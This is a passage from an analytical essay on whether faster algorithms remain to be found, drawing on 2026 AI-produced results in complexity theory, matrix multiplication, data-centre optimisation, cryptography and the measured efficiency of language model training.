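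Returns can also recover when someone finds a new method. Between 1990 and August 2026, researchers lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication by about 0.005, mostly by refining one family of methods. That October, OpenAI's model started from polynomials instead and lowered it by another 0.121, about 25 times as much. The previous 36 years of slow progress were evidence only that the old methods were nearly used up. But one such jump doesn't refute the general trend of falling returns, since chip makers also changed their methods many times and their research productivity still fell.

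### What decades of failure show

The second argument for exhaustion is that able people have looked for faster algorithms for decades without finding them. How much this proves depends on how thoroughly they looked. Suppose the chance that a problem has a shortcut starts at 50%, and that decades of work would find an existing shortcut 90% of the time. If the work finds nothing, the chance drops to 9%. But if the work would find one that exists only 20% of the time, the chance drops only to 44%.

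Events in 2026 suggest that people had often searched less thoroughly than they thought. In October an OpenAI model proved in eight pages that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical exceptions that had obstructed the study of prime numbers for decades. The Oxford mathematician Ben Green soon reduced the proof to five pages. Abhishek Saha, another mathematician, asked why people had missed it for so long if five pages were enough, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了*, 2026). The result shows that many experts can overlook a short argument for decades, although it is not an algorithm.

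One reason is that people rarely search where they expect to find nothing. Anyone who accepted ETH had good reason not to look for a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, so each further year without one added little evidence that none exists.

People also tend to search with the same tools. One old problem asks how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four with a network of 1,581 points. OpenAI's model later ruled out five by showing that any painting with five colours would lead to another whose coloured regions were "measurable" in a weak sense, and that no such painting exists. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings before, but had not used them to settle the general question. Gasarch (2026),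 in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, at first assumed that the model had searched cleverly for a larger network.

Failure to find an algorithm is stronger evidence that none exists when many separate searches would all have led to the same discovery. Gasarch finds this a better reason to believe P ≠ NP than the failures on any single problem. An efficient algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give efficient algorithms for all of them, so people working on thousands of these problems have in effect been looking for the same thing. By contrast, Gasarch notes on the Computational Complexity blog that the 3SUM problem has only about 15 to 20 known equivalents.

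In October 2026 Anthropic found an algorithm for 3SUM that takes about n^1.9992 steps, although most experts had believed that no exponent below 2 was possible. Another Anthropic algorithm finds the shortest route between every pair of points in a network in about n^2.9995 steps if the lengths are whole numbers. Experts had expected 3 to be the lowest possible exponent. A problem's equivalence to many others doesn't guarantee that a faster algorithm is impossible either. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT also gives one for clique and many other problems, and people had failed to find one for any of them before October.

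### Wide gaps and the barriers to closing them

Able people have also tried for decades to prove that shortcuts do not exist, mostly without success for the hardest problems. Nearly two-thirds of the textbook problems have an algorithm that matches a known lower bound, but for NP-complete problems the gap between the best algorithm and the best lower bound is enormous. 凤凰网 reports that in June 2026 Fortnow advised anyone hoping to prove P ≠ NP to start with the far easier claim that satisfiability has no quadratic-time algorithm, and added that they would not succeed there either. A 3-SAT problem with 1,000 variables and 4,000 conditions takes about 12,000 symbols to write down. A quadratic algorithm would need on the order of a hundred million steps, while the 1.307ⁿ method needs about 10¹¹⁶. Nobody has ruled out that the number of steps required is near the lower figure.

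Complexity theorists have found three *barriers*, which are proofs that whole families of methods cannot settle P versus NP. These barriers explain why the lower bounds are missing, so this gap does not by itself show that there is room for improvement.

**Relativization.** In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered what would happen if every program could consult the same *oracle*, a black box that answers questions of one fixed kind in a single step. Many classical proofs, in which one program simulates another, work with any oracle. But P = NP with some oracles and P ≠ NP with others. Suppose the oracle recognises at most one secret string of n bits, and the problem is to decide whether such a string exists. Checking a proposed string takes one question, but searching for it can take 2ⁿ, so P ≠ NP with this oracle. With another oracle, which solves every problem that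 needs only a polynomial amount of memory, being able to guess and check adds nothing, so P = NP. Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that a method that gives the same result with every oracle therefore cannot settle whether P = NP.

**Natural proofs.** In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich examined proofs that small Boolean circuits cannot compute certain functions. Most of these proofs use a property that random functions usually have and functions with small circuits never have. Given a table of all the function's values, a program can test for the property fairly quickly. Such a test would distinguish random functions from pseudorandom ones, which look random but can be computed by small circuits. Much of cryptography assumes that no efficient test can do this. If that assumption is correct, no proof of this type can show that NP-complete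 problems need large circuits.

Some later proofs avoided the relativization barrier by turning logical formulas into polynomials. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the idea of an oracle to cover these methods and showed that the methods cannot settle P versus NP either. They called this barrier algebrization.

Because of the barriers, we would probably lack proofs of lower bounds even if no shortcuts existed, so the lack of proofs is weak evidence for shortcuts. The relativization barrier also applies to proofs that P = NP, so an efficient algorithm for NP-complete problems would have to use some feature of them that is lost when programs can consult an arbitrary oracle.

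When a gap closes, the answer can be anywhere inside it. Before October 2026, the exponent of matrix multiplication was known only to be between 2 and 2.371. It turned out to be 2.25, so only a third of the apparent room for improvement was real. Another gap closed at the end that favours algorithms. It concerned how many fewer input bits a quantum computer may need to read than an ordinary computer that makes random choices, for yes-or-no questions defined on every input. In 1998 researchers knew only that the largest possible advantage was a power between 2 and 6, and they later narrowed this to between 3 and 4. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI's model showed it is essentially 4.

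### How well experts predicted the answers

The results of autumn 2026 make it possible to check what experts had believed.

| Question | What most experts expected | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does 3-SAT need exponential time (ETH)? | Yes | No |
| Is 2 the lowest exponent for 3SUM? | Yes | No, 1.9992 is possible |
| Is 3 the lowest exponent for shortest routes between all pairs of points? | Yes | No, 2.9995 is possible for whole-number lengths |
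| Can a suitable oracle make every quantum operation efficient? | No | Yes |
| Is 2 the exponent of matrix multiplication? | Yes | No, it is 9/4 |
| Is the Unique Games Conjecture true? | Opinions differed | Yes |
| Is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture true? | Yes | Yes |
| Can programs with very little memory do without random choices? | Yes | Yes |

Experts erred in opposite directions on ETH and the matrix exponent. They ruled out a shortcut for 3-SAT that exists, and many expected one for matrix multiplication that does not, at least for arithmetic circuits. Overall, the table has more errors of pessimism about algorithms than of optimism. Gasarch looked back at four favourite hardness assumptions (the first three rows of the table and Unique Games) and counted one success.

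The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was a correct prediction that a class of shortcuts does not exist. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis considered quantum computers that answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits. They wanted to show that for most strings, an ordinary computer needs to read at most polynomially more bits than the quantum computer.

If a quantum algorithm consults the string T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits with degree at most 2T. The conjecture is that at least one bit substantially influences the value of such a polynomial unless the polynomial is nearly constant. An ordinary program can read that bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, find the next influential bit and repeat. When no influential bit is left, the polynomial is nearly constant, so the program can output the answer the quantum algorithm would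 almost certainly give.

In November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof, obtained with an internal Claude model, that a polynomial of degree d has a bit with influence of at least about 1/d⁶. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that this does not affect quantum algorithms that exploit a pattern in their input, such as Shor's algorithm for factoring.

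The table is a biased sample of expert opinion, because people remember and discuss surprises. It also counts large and small errors equally. Experts were wrong about the exact limit for 3SUM, but they were almost right about how fast programs could solve it. For a billion numbers, the new exponent would save less than 2% of the steps, even ignoring hidden constants. It would take about 10³⁷⁶ numbers to save half.

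Some of their confidence came from a preference for simple numbers, which Gasarch (2026) calls "pretty" in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* One of his examples is the travelling salesman problem. When the direct route between two cities is never longer than a route through a third, an algorithm from 1976 guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Some people thought 1.5 was optimal, but in 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered the factor by 10⁻³⁶.

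A 2019 algorithm multiplies two n-bit integers in about n log n steps, which also looked like a natural limit. OpenAI's model lowered the power of the logarithm from 1 to 1 − 2⁻⁸², and others soon lowered it to about 1 − 2⁻¹⁴. But the rule sometimes works, as when Gasarch judged 2.25 pretty enough to be the true exponent of matrix multiplication.

Forecasts of when people or machines would settle a question did no better. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, Fortnow (2016) accepted that nobody could be completely confident in SETH or the Unique Games Conjecture, but thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them in the near future. That forecast held for ten years. But on September 1, 2026, Fortnow and Gasarch agreed that AI might not solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven, each with a million-dollar prize) for a while. A week later, OpenAI announced a solution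 to the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as Gasarch (2026) recounts in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*.

### The October release as a search

OpenAI's release of October 6 gives a rare count of failures as well as successes. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It sorted the 722 resulting papers into 372 families, each covering one problem or a group of related ones, for a yield of 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Full solutions alone give a yield of about 5.9%.

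The average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The Navier–Stokes proof, by contrast, took 10,000 agents and cost about $15 million, according to press reports.

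The three hours are averaged over results, not attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts had also taken three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per result. That is still very little, since a mathematician can easily spend years on one such problem.

In the catalogue that Fortnow (2026) put together in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 40 of the 372 families (11%) are in theoretical computer science. Judging by their titles, about 20 of the 40 give new algorithms or show how one kind of computation can replace another. About 12 prove hardness results or lower bounds, and the rest are mixed or concern something else.

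The roughly 20 families of new algorithms in the release are evidence against exhaustion in this field, because each contains a shortcut that people had missed. The dozen families of impossibility proofs are evidence for it, since they show that there was no shortcut to find. These counts don't imply that five out of eight open questions have a shortcut, because the barriers make some impossibility proofs especially hard to find, and a single family may cover many problems, as the Unique Games theorem does.

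The algorithms also vary greatly in value. For Subset Sum with n numbers, OpenAI's model lowered the running time from about 2^(0.5n), a record from the 1970s, to 2^(0.49n). With 100 numbers, this halves the work at best. The gain was larger for matching, the problem of pairing up as many linked points in a network as possible. The standard bound since 1980 had been about m√n steps for n points and m links, but the new algorithm takes only slightly more than m steps on sparse networks. With a million points, the two formulas differ by a factor of 1,000, ignoring the factors they leave out.

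### Why the yield is not a general rate

The yield of 9.3% depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. A model does not become five times worse in a few weeks, so the difference presumably came from the choice of problems and the computing power used on each.

"Open" is also a loose category. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", but some had been solved years before the list was updated, as Quanta Magazine reports. Other problems may have stayed open because few people ever worked on them. Solving many such problems would be better evidence that they had been neglected than that the search was powerful.

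The failures are equally hard to interpret. The October release contained no proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, though Aaronson assumed that OpenAI had tried to find one. A different AI system found a proof within weeks. The algorithm that refuted ETH also came after the release. So one model's failure to solve a problem in a few hours doesn't show that the problem is beyond AI, let alone that it has no solution.

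A fixed list of problems and a fixed budget would make results easier to compare. The research organisation Epoch AI set up such a test with 68 open Erdős problems and a default budget of $300 per problem, partly because AI companies had disclosed little about how they obtained their best results. The test can show whether one system searches better than another, but problems from one mathematician are not a random sample of open questions.

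All these lists contain only problems that somebody wrote down, so the 4,000 leave out shortcuts for problems that nobody has posed. They also leave out discoveries that companies keep to themselves. In late November, Aaronson was "virtually certain", based on several sources, that AI companies had important unpublished results in cryptography, though their exact nature was unclear. If these include new ways to break codes, the published record understates how many shortcuts AI has found.

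Gasarch doubts that even ten years of failure by AI would show that known techniques can't solve a problem, because AI may still miss connections between distant fields, or companies may stop trying. He also raises the possibility that within ten years AI will have done all the mathematics that known techniques allow. Progress would then depend on new ideas, from people or machines. Experts disagree about whether P versus NP already needs such ideas. In early November Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that it does, and that AI won't come up with them on its own. Three weeks later, after the lower bound for matrix multiplication, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

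## When a new shortcut makes a practical difference

The algorithms that AI systems found in autumn 2026 for 3-SAT, 3SUM and matrix multiplication save no time on real inputs. But a data-centre scheduling rule that saves less than 1% frees thousands of machines. Unpublished findings about cryptography have also led governments and companies to replace encryption across the internet more quickly. The practical value of a faster algorithm depends on the size of real inputs, the constants hidden in its running time, the hardware that runs it, and how much of the total work it speeds up.

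### The crossover size

An algorithm with a lower growth rate often has a larger constant factor, so it is slower on small inputs and becomes faster only above a certain input size, called the *crossover size*. Suppose an old method takes n² steps and a new one takes 1,000 × n^1.5. The two are equal when n^0.5 = 1,000, so the crossover is at n = 1 million. If the new method takes 1,000 × n^1.9 steps, the crossover is at n = 10³⁰, which is too large for any practical input. In general, if the new constant is C times the old one and the exponent falls by d, the crossover is at n = C^(1/d).

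| Change in growth rate | Crossover if the new constant is 10 times larger | Crossover if it is 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ to n³ | 16 | 24 |
| n³ to n² | 10 | 1,000 |
| n² to n log₂ n | 59 | About 14,000 |
| n² to n^1.9 | 10¹⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| n^2.371 to n^2.25 | About 2 × 10⁸ | About 6 × 10²⁴ |

Replacing an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one like this saves time even on fairly small inputs, despite a large constant factor. When the exponent drops only slightly, the constant factor determines whether the new algorithm is faster in practice. The last row shows the improvement from the August 2026 matrix multiplication record to the optimal exponent, where the real constants are far larger than 1,000.

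A program can also contain both methods and switch between them. Libraries for arithmetic on very long numbers multiply by the school method up to a few hundred digits. Beyond that they use Anatoly Karatsuba's 1960 method, which replaces four half-length multiplications with three, and for still longer numbers they use Fourier transforms. A new algorithm can therefore be useful even if it is faster only for some of the input sizes that occur in practice.

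### Algorithms that win only on impossible inputs

Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan, who write a blog on complexity theory, coined the term "galactic" for algorithms that are faster only on inputs too large to ever arise in practice. The new 3-SAT algorithm is galactic, and so is the n log n method for multiplying integers that David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found in 2019. Their proof covers numbers with at least 2^(1729¹²) bits, where the exponent is about 7 × 10³⁸. They wanted to know what growth rate was possible, so they did not try to lower this threshold.

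An impractical algorithm sometimes leads to a practical one. Linear programming is the problem of finding the best plan when the goal and constraints are linear, for example finding the cheapest mix of feeds that gives cattle enough of each nutrient. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan found the first polynomial algorithm for it, which was too slow to compete with existing programs. Five years later Narendra Karmarkar found another polynomial algorithm, and most commercial software for the problem now includes algorithms derived from it.

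That software competes with the simplex method from the 1940s, which moves from corner to corner of the region of permitted plans. Simplex usually needs few moves in practice. But on November 24, 2026, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news about AI and mathematics. In some of these regions, therefore, even the shortest route between two corners has more steps than any polynomial allows, so no rule for choosing the next corner can make simplex polynomial in the worst case. In the same release, OpenAI gave a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, in which the number of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Theorists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. It may change little for companies that solve these problems every day, because their existing programs already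 handle most of them quickly.

### The machine

Step counts leave out the time spent moving data, which can greatly shift the crossover. Multiplying two 16-by-16 matrices by the school method takes 7,936 additions and multiplications. One round of Strassen's formulas, with the school method for the seven smaller products, takes 7,872. The crossover by step count is therefore at 16 rows, but on real processors it is usually in the hundreds or thousands.

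Strassen's method replaces multiplication of blocks with extra addition of blocks. When a processor multiplies two blocks, it uses each number many times after fetching it from memory. When it adds them, it fetches two numbers, performs one operation and writes the result back, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. AI chips add to Strassen's disadvantage because their special circuits multiply small matrices extremely fast but can't do the additions at the same rate. The method also loses some accuracy to rounding, and AI systems already use short, imprecise numbers to save time.

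### The share of the total time

A shortcut speeds up only the step it applies to. Suppose a program takes 100 hours, of which one step takes 30, and a new algorithm makes that step 1,000 times faster. The step now takes about two minutes, but the rest of the program still takes 70 hours, so the whole program is only about 1.43 times faster.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about adding processors. If a step takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole program becomes

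1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. However large s is, the result can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

| Share of the time | Whole program, if the step is 2 times faster | Whole program, if the step is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 times faster | 1.05 times faster |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 91 |

Doubling the speed of a step that takes 90% of a program's running time saves more time than making a step that takes 30% a thousand times faster. To make a whole program ten times faster, engineers have to speed up steps that account for at least 90% of its running time.

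Amdahl's formula assumes that people keep doing the same work. In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that they often use a faster machine to do more. In the 100-hour program, users could keep the total at 100 hours and make the improved step do 1,000 times as much. If that step is a weather model's simulation of clouds, they might get a much better forecast in the same time. Amdahl's speedup of 1.43 wouldn't measure that benefit. If doing more of the step doesn't improve the result, Amdahl's figure is the right one.

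### Small gains on a very large scale

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports the savings from modest improvements that affect a lot of computing. A system of the same name found the improvements by using language models to search for better programs.

The search described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) works like selective breeding. The system keeps a population of programs. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. The best programs go back into the population and the cycle repeats. If the score is the time a program takes on a real machine, it includes the hidden constants and the time spent moving data. A galactic algorithm would then score very badly, so this kind of search finds only improvements that work at the sizes tested.

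One of AlphaEvolve's programs is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine whose memory is full can't take more jobs even if its processors are idle, so a poor combination of jobs wastes hardware. Google DeepMind found that the new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, equivalent to 7,000 machines in a fleet of a million.

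AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into blocks in a *kernel* (a short routine that a chip runs over and over) used to train Google's Gemini models. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. We can use Amdahl's formula to estimate the kernel's share of the training time from these figures. Making a kernel 1.23 times faster removes about 19% of its running time. If that came to 1% of the total, the kernel took only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5%.

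For another kernel, which calculates how strongly each word in a text should influence the others, the gain was up to 32.5%. These are all constant-factor gains in code that experts had already tuned. They are small, and it would take 69 savings of 1% each to halve the training time. But Google could use them immediately, on inputs of the size it actually had.

AlphaEvolve also found a structural shortcut, a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's formulas need. Applying it recursively saves about 12% of Strassen's multiplications for matrices with 4,096 rows, and more for larger ones. This result attracted more attention from mathematicians than the kernels did, but the savings Google reported in its own operations came from the scheduling rule and the kernels.

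In July 2026 Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers, according to 钟's *谷歌 AlphaEvolve 正式上线，提供"进化式代码优化即服务"* (2026). A customer marks the code to improve and sets limits on memory or delay, and the price depends on the size of the task and the length of the search. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the same method to programs that calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. These programs are so much slower than ordinary ones that a constant-factor speedup can determine whether anybody uses them. Here too a human programmer must supply the instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. The approach therefore suits problems where a computer can score an answer with little computation, and a program's speed is one of the easiest things to score.

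### Why cryptography is different

Most people are worse off when a problem has no fast algorithm, but cryptography depends on such problems. RSA, the cipher behind the RSA-129 challenge, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Other systems rely on a problem about elliptic curves that also seems to take an enormous number of steps.

Designers of these systems choose keys long enough that the best known attack would take, for example, 2¹²⁸ steps. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. A constant-factor speedup of 1,000 would be harmless, because the attack would still take about 11 billion years. But an algorithm that needed only 2⁶⁴ steps would finish in about 18 seconds on the same computer.

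Amdahl's limit offers little protection, because the hard calculation is nearly all of the attacker's work. The size of the input doesn't help either, because a public standard fixes it and millions of devices use the same few sizes. A shortcut that works at those sizes works against all of those devices. It would also work on old messages. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt it later.

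None of this requires P = NP. Factoring is probably easier than the NP-complete problems, and a fast algorithm for it could exist even if P ≠ NP. Conversely, the cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice. The proof might contain only a galactic algorithm, or no algorithm at all.

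### What Anthropic published about lattices

A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curves, so NIST, the US standards institute, has approved replacements known as post-quantum standards. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their lattices have extra algebraic structure, which makes keys shorter and calculations faster.

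On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure, which it found with unreleased Claude models. The algorithm's running time grows much more slowly than that of any earlier attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, had seen the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the scale of the attack at the sizes in use as "galactic".

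The attack's running time has the form n^(c log n), where n measures the size of each structured component and c depends on how many components there are. Both standards use n = 256. If c were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, this would be 2⁶⁴ steps. CIRG estimates that for the smallest versions of the standards, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. Hidden constants account for the difference. The best earlier attacks are also far from practical, but they need much less computation.

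The attack gains an advantage only as n grows, but the standards keep n fixed and raise security by adding more components of the same size. Moving to a stronger version of ML-KEM therefore does not bring n to the crossover.

The result still has value. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon but is unsure whether the improvements will reduce the computing resources it needs at the sizes used in practice. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic now has somewhat less long-term confidence in structured lattices. Anthropic's other papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which give slower systems. The company found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Other researchers have used OpenAI's refutation of ETH to attack structured lattices with ordinary computers in slightly less than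 exponential time, so one theoretical shortcut has already produced another.

CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer operations. It also suggests combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker would need a shortcut for each.

### The unpublished weaknesses

Two days after Anthropic's papers appeared, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US government systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. One reason it gave was that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. In a separate statement with two other US agencies, it said these disclosures "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). At first it was unclear whether the warning referred to the lattice papers.

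Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI settled this in a joint statement on December 5. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are not publishing their methods.

The statement confirms part of what Scott Aaronson had heard from several sources in November. It doesn't name the affected systems or specify the resources an attack would require. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote after a confidential briefing that people should assume the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. The companies have not confirmed this. The NSA's guidance still allows RSA with longer keys as a stopgap for systems that can't change yet. That would be odd advice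 if RSA were broken at every key length, although an agency that wanted to hide the details might give it anyway. Rumours that AI had nearly settled P versus NP also circulated that week, but neither company has announced such a result.

The secrecy makes it hard to say how much these findings count against the exhaustion claim. Cryptographers have had strong incentives to find weaknesses in widely used systems and have looked for decades, so a large shortcut there would be among the best evidence that important ones remain. A shortcut that reduces an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹²⁰ would be much weaker evidence. Public information is consistent with either.

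The new weaknesses had practical effects before anyone had publicly used them to break a widely used system. An executive order from June 2026 had given US agencies until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years on their own migration but now aim to finish it in the first half of 2027. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply within days. The remaining work is slow and expensive. Experts told Basu and Sabin that many organisations don't know which cryptographic algorithms they use, and that some will have to replace physical equipment.

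### Where a shortcut falls

Premise 2 of the exhaustion argument is that large gains in algorithms come from structural shortcuts. This is nearly true for breaking ciphers, since ordinary tuning can't make an attack 2⁶⁴ times faster. But it is unreliable for most other computing, as the gains from tuning the matrix program show.

So the fact that many recent shortcuts are galactic doesn't show that the remaining ones are negligible, and a famous theorem may not have a large practical effect. Even a dramatic improvement in matrix multiplication would make a language model cheaper to train only if it worked on matrices with thousands of rows, on chips built for the school method. The saving would then depend on how much of the training time had been spent multiplying matrices.

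## How much room is left in the algorithms of AI

The largest possible gains in AI come from reducing the amount of arithmetic a model needs, because a better way of learning could make most of a training run unnecessary, while a faster way to multiply matrices would only make the same run cheaper. Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on that amount, so estimates of the remaining room rely on past rates of improvement and on comparisons with the human brain, which also learns language.

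### Efficiency without an exact answer

Learning has no definite end point, unlike sorting, which is finished when the list is in order. Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or word fragment), and its predictions can always be a little better or worse. Researchers therefore choose a level of performance and ask how much computation or data a method needs to reach it.

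The usual measure of a language model's performance is its *loss*, also called log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 10%, its loss on that token is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If it gives 50%, the loss is 0.69. The model's loss on a text is the average over many tokens that it did not see in training, and lower is better.

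Loss falls in a regular way as training runs grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a formula that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to results. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. E is the *irreducible loss*, which would remain even with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data. Training takes about 6ND operations. A better algorithm lowers the loss in the same way a larger N or D would.

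*Effective compute* is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, and a year later finds a method that reaches the same loss with a third as many. With 10²⁵ operations, the new method produces a model as good as the old one would have with 3 × 10²⁵, so the company's effective compute has tripled. If the company also buys 2.5 times as much hardware, and each chip is 1.5 times as good, effective compute grows by 3 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 11 times. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses these three factors and rounds the result down to 10 times a year. If the hardware stayed fixed, effective compute would only triple each year.

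### How fast the algorithms have improved

Ho and colleagues estimated the past growth of that last factor using results from 2012 to 2023 for 231 language models on three standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 22,000 times over a decade. This estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 14 months, which over a decade would mean gains of 17 million and 380 times respectively. They also found that growth in physical compute had improved the models even more than better algorithms had.

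Later work has not settled the rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. The estimates disagree partly because a new method may save a larger share of the compute in a large training run than in a small one. Ho and colleagues' preferred version of the formula leaves this possibility out, but versions that allowed for it fitted their data almost as well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress from benchmark scores instead, but has too few suitable models to test whether savings grow with scale.

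*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) experimentally compared the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, a leading earlier design. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can access every earlier token directly. In small models, most of the changes since the LSTM each improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together made training only 7.9 times more efficient, so the gains overlapped.

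They then trained both designs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew as the target became harder, from 7.9 times at a loss of 3.4 to 29 times at a loss of 2.5 (both measured above the irreducible part). Extending the trend to a typical large training run of 2023, with about 10²² operations, gave these estimates:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Does the gain depend on scale? |
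|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | Yes |
| The other changes together | 2.6 times | No |
| Total | About 3,360 times | |

The second change corrected an earlier rule that had led developers to make models too large for the amount of data they used. Counted in doublings, the first two changes account for 88% of the total gain. The transformer is much like a structural shortcut because its advantage grows with the size of the job, while most of the other changes are constant-factor gains. Premise 2 of the exhaustion argument, that large gains come from structural shortcuts, fits language model training better than it fits most other software.

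This makes past progress a poor guide to what software could achieve on fixed hardware. Suppose a company trains the same design of transformer every year and only increases the compute. Its algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. If the compute stopped growing, the apparent gain would stop too. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the decade's algorithmic progress may have been only about 20-fold, which is less than the gain from hardware.

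The figure of 352 is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extended a trend far beyond the models they trained, and a small error in the LSTM's rate of improvement would change the figure a lot. Better settings might also have helped the LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale up. But when the team changed the gap between the two designs' exponents by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

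Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that growing compute inflates measured progress, but expects the effect to be small in AI companies' figures because they probably compare each year's methods with the previous year's rather than with a design from 2012. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, an apparent gain of 3.3 times. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company can train a smaller model with the new methods at last year's scale of 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the corrected gain is 2.5 times. Davidson wants companies to publish such comparisons because the real correction could be much larger or smaller.

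Much of the progress may have come from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the best public model designs and the best public data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs only 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times more efficient over six years, which is a little less than doubling each year.

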